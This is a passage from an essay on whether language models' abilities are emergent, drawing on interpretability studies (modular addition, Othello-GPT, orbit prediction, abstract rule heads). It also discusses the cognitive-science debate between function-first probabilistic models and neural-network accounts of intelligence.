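3. The more information about the world the training text contains, the more of a model's performance copying could explain.

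Therefore anyone who claims that a language model's abilities are emergent needs evidence from inside the model.

Fluid dynamics is their standard example of a shorter description. It predicts how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecules. They call this kind of description coarse-grained, and they list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where there is emergence:

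| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts leads to a new organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like water freezing, leads to such an organisation |
| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and works better by using them |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data |
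| Generalisation | Abilities acquired in one task help with different tasks |

In 2025 they judged the evidence that language models meet these conditions to be provocative but incomplete.

### Objections to the premises

Being in the knowledge-in category does not rule out emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues do not say that it does. They count bodily organs as emergent, and their examples of knowledge-in emergence include ant trails, flocks of birds and a memory network like the one Hopfield described, which is also one of McClelland's main examples. The two sides therefore agree that a system can learn and still have emergent properties, but they disagree about how much evidence a particular claim of emergence needs.

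The boundary between the two kinds is also not very sharp. A neural network consists of many similar units that all follow one update rule, which makes it seem more like a crystal than an economy. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) starts from the update rule and derives large-scale patterns that should form in the weights during training, whatever the data. This order arises spontaneously, but it isn't knowledge of anything, so it doesn't settle whether the network's knowledge is emergent.

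A bigger problem with the remark about "programming" a property into a network is that the training objective depends only on the network's outputs, so training aims at correct outputs and not at any particular way of producing them. Krakauer and colleagues count quartz's response to pressure as emergent because nothing aimed at it. By that standard, any structure a network develops to produce its outputs should also count as emergent.

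People who deny that trained-in knowledge can be emergent could reply that training selects internal structure indirectly, since structure that reduces the error tends to survive. That is true, but evolution selected hearts and eyes in the same indirect way. Their objection is fairer when it is about something that training rewards directly, such as the score on an exam that developers train a model to pass. Many abilities are not rewarded directly. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2025) observes that researchers more often discover the behaviours of generative models than engineer them.

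Krakauer and colleagues imagine a limiting case in which the variables inside a model match every detail of the outside world. Such a model would need no simpler description and would contain none. Real language models are far from this limit because they can store only a small part of their training text word for word. It is still reasonable to worry that a model has copied what the text states outright, such as the inverse square law, which probably appears there thousands of times. The worry is less reasonable for a structure that the text reflects but never mentions.

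The demand for a coarse-grained description is also ambiguous, because the description could be one that scientists use or one that the system itself uses. Physicists regard temperature as a model case of emergence, even though a gas does not use its own temperature. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues say the strongest evidence would be a system that works directly with its own compressed variables.

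In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) apply the scientists' kind of description to a language model. They recorded the activity in a middle layer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B while it solved mathematics problems. They then trained one small network to compress this activity into 128 numbers and another to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones. The compressed states were more predictable than the raw activity or several other summaries of it. When they grouped similar states, many groups corresponded to recognisable phases of work, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols or checking a result.

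The groups were only moderately easy to interpret, with an average score of 5.74 out of 10. A separate network found the compressed states, so their existence does not show that the model uses them. The better evidence that it does is that pushing the model towards a particular state changed how it approached a problem.

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead from how networks learn. He cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as redrawing all the starting weights. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences also grow, and concludes that the abilities of such networks are genuinely emergent.

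This sensitivity makes the details of a training run hard to predict, which matters for Bedau's definition. It does little to meet the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues, because if every tiny difference affected what a network knew, no simpler description could leave those differences out. They require something that stays the same when small details change, and one of the first networks that researchers understood thoroughly is an example.

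### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Counting restarts at 0 after 112, as hours restart on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

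The model soon memorised the sums it was trained on, but for a long time it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

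From the weights and activity of the trained network, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following method:

1. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. When *k* is 1, the number 100 lies 100/113 of the way round.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into a point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*), using the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and a similar one for the sine. For 100 and 20, the total is one full turn and 7/113 of another. This is the same point as 7, so the return to 0 needs no extra step.
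3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

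Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A formula based on the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas did not change the accuracy. Performance fell to the level of guessing when they removed the five frequencies from the outputs, but improved slightly when they removed everything else.

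The circles therefore provide the required simpler description, and the network uses them. Nobody wrote them into the code or the encoding, or trained the network specifically to form them. The structure did come from the data in the sense that the sums follow a circular pattern, because they return to 0. The networks also never progressed beyond memorising unless training penalised large weights, through weight decay or some similar pressure.

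Several of the five conditions seem to hold. The circles are a new "alphabet" for numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a network usually becomes simpler by standard measures when it changes from memorising to generalising, which suggests compression. Criticality is more doubtful because the circles had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400 and were largely in place by pass 9,400, before the accuracy jumped. The network also generalised only to new sums of the same kind, whereas Krakauer and colleagues have in mind different kinds of tasks from those in training.

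A later result bears on their limiting case. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 middle units on all 529 possible sums modulo 23, which left nothing to generalise to. The units still became organised by frequency, so complete data did not prevent a coarse-grained structure from forming, at least in this small case.

He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and during training one comes to dominate, usually the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Chance therefore determines which frequency each unit ends up with, but in every run the units settled on single frequencies, which is the stability missing from Havlík's argument.

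### Revisions to the 2023 account

Researchers have since corrected part of Nanda and colleagues' description. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that a model with a slightly different design learned a different method, which they named "Pizza" in contrast to the original "Clock". If small changes in design led to unrelated methods, it would be harder to find a description that left out the details.

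Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that both designs in fact form the same kind of structure. In each, the first layer after the attention step simply adds the two points on the circle, as if they were arrows from the centre. If the arrows are at angles α and β, their sum is

2 cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

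The sum of the two arrows lies along the line halfway between them, so it carries information about α + β. It gets shorter as the arrows move apart. When they point in opposite directions they cancel out, and the answer has to come from other frequencies. The Clock version, in which this layer already contains the exact angle α + β, was possible in theory but did not arise in practice.

So the circles and the frequencies remained part of the explanation, but the step that combines the numbers needed correcting. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all these networks use one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. Like a single remainder, each frequency narrows down the answer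 but doesn't determine it.

Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier. The trained networks seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers suspected an entirely different method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from how they had analysed the networks. In arithmetic modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. The networks similarly turn multiplication into addition and then use circles. Their structure is simple once the numbers are ordered by their exponents.

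Anyone applying Krakauer and colleagues' test should therefore be careful with negative results. The multiplication network had a simple structure even during the several years when nobody had a short description of it.

### Addition in language models

Language models are a harder case because they learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion weights add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent numbers on something like a helix, or spiral, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 separates odd from even.

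To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal activity for that number with the helix for the original one. In GPT-J, one of the three models, this restored most of the model's preference for the original answer. The helix has only nine components, but inserting it was 86% as effective as copying over the full activity. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activity for the number.

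Nobody wrote the helix down or trained the models to form it, but its circles of 10 and 100 reflect the decimal system people write in, so the knowledge-in label fits well here. On other tasks (division, multiplication and a simple equation), a general-purpose summary of the activity worked better than the helix, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had concluded that the same three models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules, each carried out by particular units. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a model could represent numbers on a helix and use many small rules to get the answer from it.

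### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play and had to predict the next one. Its training data did not state that there was a board or that discs could change colour. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times.

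The researchers then used a probe to look for the board in the model's internal activity. A probe is a small separate network that predicts some piece of information from that activity. Theirs classified each square as black, white or empty. It misclassified only 1.7% of squares when it used the best layer of the trained model, but about a quarter when it used a model with random weights.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's activity until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. This intervention reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for boards that could never occur in a real game.

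Krakauer and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the board representation is responsible for the predictions. That seems too harsh, given how closely the predictions followed the altered boards. One reason for caution was that the simplest kind of probe, a weighted sum of the activity, had failed, so the more powerful probe might have computed part of the board state rather than read it from the model. Later in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of this worry. The simple probe worked very well once they used it to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. They could also change the model's predictions by adding the corresponding pattern to its activity.

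The "bag of heuristics" objection is more substantial. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found that Othello-GPT works out the board using many separate local rules, with no single general procedure for flipping discs. For instance, one unit might respond only when a player has just taken a certain square and the discs beside it form a certain pattern. If they are right, the model has a compact summary of the game so far but calculates it clumsily. The summary can still count as emergent by the compression condition, but the calculation has a much weaker claim to being emergent.

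Research from 2025 is mixed. Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned similar representations of the board, so the result does not depend on one design. Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave an Othello model a little extra training to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same legal moves as the real board. The model appears to have kept mainly the information it needed for its task.

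The program that generated the random games must have kept track of a board, so in one sense a person did write the structure down. But that program was not part of the model, which never received a board and was trained only to predict moves.

### Orbits without gravity

The same group's study of planetary orbits is the best example of a model that predicts well without finding the law behind its data. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around stars under Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is

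F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million of these simulated sequences. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

If the model had learned Newton's law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict forces as well, but it predicted them badly. A program that searches for simple formulas was then used to describe the predicted forces. The formulas it found were nonsense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same search recovered Newton's law for a comparison method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

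In this case, people had written the law into the program that produced every training example. The training objective did not target the law, and the model did not learn it. So a trained model does not automatically learn whatever produced its data, which counts against the idea that training on rich data amounts to programming.

The model may still have had a simple description of orbits. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its path without considering force. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that what a model learns about orbits depends on its design. The original model treated positions as separate symbols, much like words. When they represented positions as continuous numbers and added some noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited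 it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of forces.

The restriction to recent positions reflects a general assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, and it includes nothing about gravity. But Liu and colleagues chose it hoping to find forces, so they came closer to aiming for the structure than anyone did with the circles or the board.

### Abstract rules

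Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models follow a pattern regardless of the words in it. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun tree sun", a model should continue "pen cup" with "pen". The rule is ABA, where A and B are variables that can stand for any word. If a model has compressed variables of its own, a task like this should reveal them.

The researchers worked mainly with a Llama model with 70 billion weights and found three groups of attention heads that act in turn. Heads in the early layers replace each word with its role, so "cat" and "sun" both become A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role from the sequence of roles in the examples. Heads in the later layers find the word that currently has that role, in this case "pen".

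To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the model on prompts with different rules and copied the activity of particular heads from one run into another. The answers changed as expected if the early and middle heads represent roles and the later heads represent words. Disabling these heads also made the model perform worse. The researchers found similar mechanisms in the Gemma and Qwen families, but the evidence was weaker in the older and smaller GPT-2 models.

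The models had many repeated patterns to learn from in their training text. Still, no one wrote a procedure for assigning words to variables, and the models were trained only to predict the next word. The roles are also a coarse-grained description of the kind Krakauer and colleagues require, since they predict the answer without specifying the prompt's words. Unlike the circles for addition, the roles work for material that shares only a pattern. However, the tests used short, simple patterns, and nobody has shown that the same heads account for longer chains of reasoning.

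### Emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separately claim that even a model with many emergent capabilities would not necessarily have emergent intelligence, which they define as using a few coarse-grained ideas to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists have applied to gravity, electricity and sound. A calculator has efficient methods for many problems but cannot turn one into another. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and say it is unproven in language models.

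*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026), the only direct reply, argues that most human thinking would fail this test. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of the 15 who had read the story found the solution without being told that it was relevant.

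Experts are often inflexible too. Kilov cites studies in which skilled bridge players adapted less well than novices to arbitrary changes in the rules, and experienced accountants had more trouble than beginners with a new tax law. He thinks experts rely mostly on a huge stock of specialised patterns. If that counts as intelligence in people, a machine with millions of narrow skills should count as intelligent too.

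Kilov presents good evidence against the idea that people usually reason by analogy. His evidence is weaker against the definition, because he accepts that discoveries such as the inverse square law are real examples of what Krakauer and colleagues describe. In another version of the tumour experiment, everyone who was told to use the story solved the problem, which fits Krakauer and colleagues' view that people can reorganise their thinking after a few words of instruction.

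Krakauer and colleagues give a good deal of weight to the human ability to learn a task from an explanation. Monkeys and humans can both learn arbitrary associations between symbols by trial and error, and both then develop similar patterns of brain activity. Humans can also develop the pattern within minutes if somebody explains the task. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model.

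In a 2025 experiment, Core Francisco Park and colleagues assigned familiar words to positions on a grid and gave a language model long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the sequence grew, the model's internal representations of the words reorganised to match the grid, although its weights did not change. But the model learned the grid from many examples rather than from an explanation, so the experiment shows rapid reorganisation but not human-style instruction.

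The evidence on analogy has also shifted. Melanie Mitchell, one of the three who proposed the definition, and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" When the alphabet was scrambled, the models' scores fell much further than people's. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also require carefully counting positions in the new alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people.

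More recent achievements are harder to explain as the work of a large collection of calculators. The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic published in October 2026 combines ideas from distant parts of mathematics, and a Claude model found its core without human input. Krakauer and colleagues admire mathematicians largely for finding new uses for existing ideas. Their 2025 statement that there was little reason to expect language models to be intelligent now looks wrong, at least as a claim about what the models can do.

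Their definition also requires intelligence to solve problems quickly and with as little energy as possible. They have a better case here, because the Claude model wrote millions of tokens to find the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. But it is debatable whether such economy belongs in the definition. A mathematician who fills a thousand notebooks before finding a short proof has still found it, and other people can then use the idea with little effort.

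## Bottom-up and top-down accounts of intelligence

The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" cover two separate disagreements about minds and machines. The first is about how to explain intelligence. Researchers can work bottom-up, from mechanisms such as units and weights to the behaviour they produce, or top-down, from the job a mind does to how anything could do it. The second is about how to build an intelligent system. Engineers can let the system learn its structure from data, which is bottom-up, or design the structure in, which is top-down. The success of large language models is a success for bottom-up construction and doesn't settle the disagreement about explanation, although people sometimes describe it as a victory for bottom-up methods in general.

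### Two contrasts, four combinations

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and the representations it uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

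The small transformer that learned modular addition can be explained at each level. It adds modulo 113, it does so by combining angles on circles, and a computer chip does the arithmetic. These explanations are compatible, but researchers disagree about which to look for first. Marr preferred the computational level. He thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics.

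Where an explanation starts does not depend on how somebody built the system:

| | Explanation starts from mechanism | Explanation starts from function |
|---|---|---|
| Structure mostly learned | The circles found in the addition network's weights | GPT-4's counting mistakes, predicted from its training task |
| Structure mostly designed | A hand-built model of how infants reach | A model of reasoning about animals that assumes a family tree |

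The GPT-4 example comes from work by Tom McCoy and colleagues in 2023. An ideal predictor of text combines the evidence in its input with a prior, so it should favour answers that are common in text. The researchers therefore expected GPT-4 to make more mistakes when the right answer was rare, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. This prediction, which did not require access to the model's weights, was correct. For example, GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 appears more than four times as often in ordinary text.

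### The 2010 exchange

In 2010 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two opposing articles about where explanations of the mind should start, each with a reply to the other. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues defend what they call a function-first approach.

1. Most of cognition consists of drawing uncertain conclusions from limited data.
2. To explain how people do this so well, researchers have to find out which representations and priors would make it possible.
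3. Probabilistic models can use any representation and any prior, so researchers can try many and let human judgments decide among them.
4. Neural network models commit researchers in advance to continuous representations and weak biases, because of a view of the brain that may be wrong.

Therefore researchers should start from function.

Their main evidence concerns property induction, in which people learn that some things have an unfamiliar property and judge whether others have it too. In one experiment, people sorted cards to rank arguments such as "Cows and chimps require biotin for hemoglobin synthesis, therefore horses do." The probabilistic model gives each argument a strength:

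strength = (prior probability that the premise animals and the conclusion animal all have the property) / (prior probability that the premise animals have it).

The prior depends on an assumed structure in which neighbours tend to share properties. Suppose a family tree puts horses next to cows and far from dolphins. The prior might give a probability of 0.05 to a property that only horses have, 0.20 to one that only horses and cows have, 0.05 to one that only horses and dolphins have, and 0.20 to one that all three have. If horses have the property, the probability that cows also have it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, while for dolphins it is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5.

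For animals, a tree predicted people's rankings better than a flat two-dimensional space did. The researchers then asked people how likely it is that a kind of Native American artifact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando is also found near all major American cities. For cities, the two-dimensional space did better than the tree. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people represent different subjects in different ways, and that only an approach open to many representations would have revealed this.

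McClelland and colleagues object that trees, grammars and hypotheses are abstractions, "occasionally useful but often misleading". For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties although they sit on distant branches of a taxonomic tree. Even the units of speech are matters of degree. Speakers pronounce almost no *t* in *softly* but more of one in *swiftly*, and *memory* has more than two syllables but fewer than three. If the mind contains no such units, then the ideal way to identify them is the wrong thing to study.

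They also reject the label "bottom-up" for their own view, saying they give equal weight to function, algorithm and implementation. They argue that mechanisms can show what the functions are. For example, many neural networks lose old knowledge when they have to learn conflicting new facts quickly. This led McClelland and two other researchers to propose in 1995 that the brain has two memory systems, the hippocampus for storing new experiences fast and the neocortex for learning general patterns slowly. Some other kinds of memory would not have this problem, so someone who ignored the mechanism would have had no reason to expect two systems.

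### Infants who reach for the wrong place

Their most detailed evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Jean Piaget devised. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under a lid on an infant's right, and each time, after a few seconds, the infant reaches for it and finds it. The experimenter then hides the toy under a second lid on the left while the infant watches. Infants of eight to ten months tend to reach to the right again, which researchers call the A-not-B error. Older infants correctly reach to the left.

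The traditional explanation is that younger infants do not yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues prefer a model of how people plan movements, in which each neuron-like unit in a field represents a direction of reach. Hiding the toy on the left activates the units for that side. During the delay, the memory of earlier reaches builds up activation on the right, which suppresses activation on the left, so the simulated infant reaches right.

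The model makes some surprising predictions, which experiments have confirmed. Infants sometimes make the error even when there is no hidden toy. They stop making it if the experimenter changes their posture so that reaching left requires a different movement plan than the earlier reaches did. Neither result can be explained by saying that infants lack a belief about objects.

This is strong evidence against Piaget's explanation, at least as a complete one. It is weaker evidence against function-first modelling because, as McClelland and colleagues acknowledge, that school had not concentrated on the task. A function-first researcher could also describe the infant's problem differently, perhaps as deciding where to reach with an unreliable memory. McClelland and colleagues would object that if researchers can choose the problem after seeing the behaviour, some "rational" account will fit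 whatever people do.

They make a similar point with an experiment on adults. People who had time to make deliberate predictions reasoned correctly about causes, but people who had to respond very quickly to the same sequence of events seemed to learn by simple association. The ideal solution was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues reply that they never claimed people were optimal. They use the ideal solution as a guide and see no conflict in different mechanisms approximating it under different conditions. They think committing to the wrong mechanism is riskier, since the networks are much simpler than real neurons and it is hard to tell why a network behaves as it does.

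The two sides also disagree about how quickly people can reorganise their concepts. Griffiths and colleagues think that a child who hears that dolphins are mammals, not fish, can rearrange her categories at once, which a neural network could not easily do. McClelland and colleagues say that people can memorise such a statement quickly but take years to reorganise their concepts. Neither article reports an experiment that settles this.

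### A program that selects its own structure

The tree and the space in the property-induction study were structures that researchers had picked. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of Griffiths's co-authors, described a program that picks one for itself. It receives data about a set of objects, such as a table of animals and their features, and searches for the form *F* (a tree, a ring, a chain and so on) and the particular structure *S* of that form that are most probable given the data *D*:

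P(*S*, *F* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *S*) P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*).

P(*D* | *S*) is high when neighbours in the structure have similar features. P(*S* | *F*) is higher for structures with fewer points, and also for simpler forms, because they allow fewer structures. Suppose nine objects each occupy one point. They can form a chain in 181,440 ways. A grid can be three by three or one by nine, so every chain is also a grid, and there are 226,800 possible grids. If each form divides its probability equally among its structures, a given chain is 1.25 times as probable under the chain form as under the grid form. The program therefore selects the chain form unless a second dimension improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh this difference.

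The program arranged US Supreme Court justices in a chain from liberal to conservative, grouped prisoners into separate cliques based on their friendships, and placed colours in a ring. When it had only a few features per animal, it sorted the animals into unconnected groups, and with more features it switched to a tree. Holyoak (2008), in *Induction as model selection*, notes that this shift is consistent with how children learn word meanings.

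This case is hard to classify as either emergent or pre-programmed. The designers did not tell the program that colours form a ring, and different data would have led it to a different answer. But they did write a grammar that generates the possible forms, including rings. This is McClelland and colleagues' main complaint about such models. Griffiths and colleagues answer that every model, including a neural network, builds in a set of hypotheses, and that theirs simply makes the set explicit. This is true, but the sets are very different. A network's weights can approximate a blend of two structures or something that fits no named form, whereas Kemp and Tenenbaum's program has to select one of the forms its grammar generates.

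The program's final knowledge has three parts. Its designers programmed in what a ring is. The program learned the order of the colours around the ring from the data. It also learned from the data that colours form a ring rather than a tree, but it did so by selecting among answers that the designers had made available. The more general learner in the oatmeal example learned that heat matters in the same way, and few people would call that knowledge emergent.

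Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, removed the list of forms. Their program considers every possible pattern of links between groups of objects, and its prior only discourages links:

P(*S*) ∝ e^(−β × number of links).

They usually set β to 6. Each extra link then divides the prior probability by e⁶, or about 400, so the program keeps a link only if it makes the data at least 400 times as probable. When they gave it people's ratings of how similar 14 colours are, it produced the ring, which uses only 14 of the 91 possible links. From data on 102 features of 33 animals, it produced a structure much like a tree, with extra links that put aquatic mammals near fish and penguins. The earlier program could not have represented those links, which are the kind of exception that McClelland and colleagues had complained about.

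Lake and colleagues call the ring emergent, which is right in the sense that nobody wrote it down. They chose a preference for few links after noticing that the forms people find natural tend to have few, but that preference is not specific to rings.

Under Bedau's definition, by contrast, the ring is not weakly emergent in either program. Both programs score structures with a formula, and the answer is the structure with the highest score. Somebody could in principle find it by checking all the structures in any order, without following the program's own steps. In practice, the programs search by trial and error and can stop at a structure that isn't the best. Which structure they stop at might be weakly emergent. The test that Krakauer and colleagues propose is also awkward to apply here, because both programs produce a short description that predicts the data, but their designers built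 them to do that.

The newer program also changes what the property-induction results show. Lake and colleagues used it to predict the same human rankings. For mammals it did about as well as the tree, and for cities it did much better than the tree but somewhat worse than the two-dimensional space. With one setting of β, the links it produced for mammals looked little like a tree, yet its predictions still had a correlation of 0.94 with people's rankings in one task and 0.87 in another. The original comparison showed that a tree predicts people's judgments about animals better than a plane does, but it did not show that people have a tree in mind, since a much less tidy structure predicts those judgments equally well.

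Holyoak raises the related question of whose mind, if anyone's, contains the structure. Primatologists can describe the order of dominance in a troop of monkeys, but the monkeys probably have no explicit idea of it. He also doubts that discovery always means selecting the best fit from a list. Kepler worked for years on the orbit of Mars, trying a circle and then an oval before arriving at an ellipse, and along the way he developed a rough physical theory of how the sun moves the planets.

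Other function-first models build their hypotheses out of smaller pieces. The learner in Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* combines a few basic operations, such as joining strings and flipping a coin, into programs. From strings such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, it constructed a program that writes an *a* and a *b* and then, with probability 2/3, inserts another copy of the whole pattern between them. The program therefore produces *ab* with probability 1/3 and *aabb* with probability 2/9. It is equivalent to a grammar, although the designers supplied only the operations. So an explanation can start from function and still leave most of the structure to be learned.

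### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against designing structure into programs comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods for learning from rewards. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook these programs. He expected this to continue as long as computing kept getting cheaper.

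Developments since then have mostly supported Sutton's argument. Transformers have largely replaced designs with more built-in structure, first in language and then in vision. But the general methods have always included some human design. AlphaZero had the rules of chess and a search procedure built in, and Sutton himself mentioned that vision networks kept convolution. His argument is stronger against building in detailed knowledge of a subject than against building in anything at all.

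The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes two questions that this debate often conflates. One is whether human-level AI is possible without domain-specific structure in its initial state. The other is whether leaving out such structure is the most practical way to achieve it.

Long thinks the answer to the first question is clearly yes. Arguments to the contrary often rely on the claim that children hear too little language to learn grammar without innate help, but AI systems can have far more data than a child. He adds that evolution produced human minds without starting from any knowledge of language or physics. This is a good argument about what is possible but not much of a guide to engineering, since evolution took billions of years and the minds it produced may well have a good deal of innate structure themselves.

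Long sees a practical trade-off between the effort of designing structure and the resources needed to learn it, and he judges that evidence from the past decade favours learning. Marcus had concluded from AlphaZero that AI researchers need to give more attention to innateness. That conclusion has not held up well as a forecast of what would produce capable systems, since language models with very little domain-specific design now write software and prove new theorems.

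The better case for built-in structure rests on how much data a learner needs. Children learn from much less language than large models do, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take this as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases. The BabyLM results make the gap look smaller for much of grammar, but networks trained on child-sized data have not yet shown that they can reason well with symbols.

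Two systems from 2025, TabPFN and a network that McCoy and Griffiths trained to prefer nested patterns, show that designed structure can help when data are scarce. In both cases, the designers put the structure into synthetic data, and the network learned it through ordinary training. Sutton recommends general methods such as training, but he warns against building in this kind of structure.

This technique, in which a network is trained on many small tasks so that it learns new ones faster, is a form of meta-learning. Suppose each task is to learn a new category from a few pictures, and the members of each category have the same shape but different colours. The network will learn to classify new pictures by shape. If the tasks had grouped pictures by colour, it would have learned to classify by colour instead. The network learns this bias from the tasks, but whoever wrote them decided what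 it would be. Developers of language models do something similar, though less precisely, when they add computer code to the training text or use a program to check the model's reasoning.

The success of learned models therefore largely answers Long's question about possibility. It also supports learning as the practical choice where data and computing are plentiful. It does not show how children learn, because they do not receive trillions of words or the same training, or how best to build a system for a subject with only a few hundred examples.

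### Symbols in learned networks

Engineers can build a capable network without understanding it. Such a network explains very little about intelligence, but it can still refute a claim about what intelligence requires.

In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", unless the networks implemented a system of symbols. Griffiths and colleagues replied in 2025 that networks now pass the tests people once used as evidence of symbols in the mind. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. People also don't follow symbolic rules perfectly, and networks trained by meta-learning have matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models have.

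They propose keeping both kinds of account, at different levels. Symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks solve, which is Marr's computational level. Networks describe how those problems are approximately solved, which is the algorithmic level. This is a considerable change from 2010, when Griffiths and his co-authors treated weak biases as a commitment of neural network models. They now accept that a network can acquire strong biases through training.

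McClelland and colleagues could accept much of this, but probably not the description of language as a symbolic system. The 2025 paper defends the computational role of symbols partly on the grounds that successful networks learn from data produced by symbolic systems, including natural language. But if *softly* and *swiftly* contain different amounts of a *t*, then whether language is a symbolic system is part of the disagreement.

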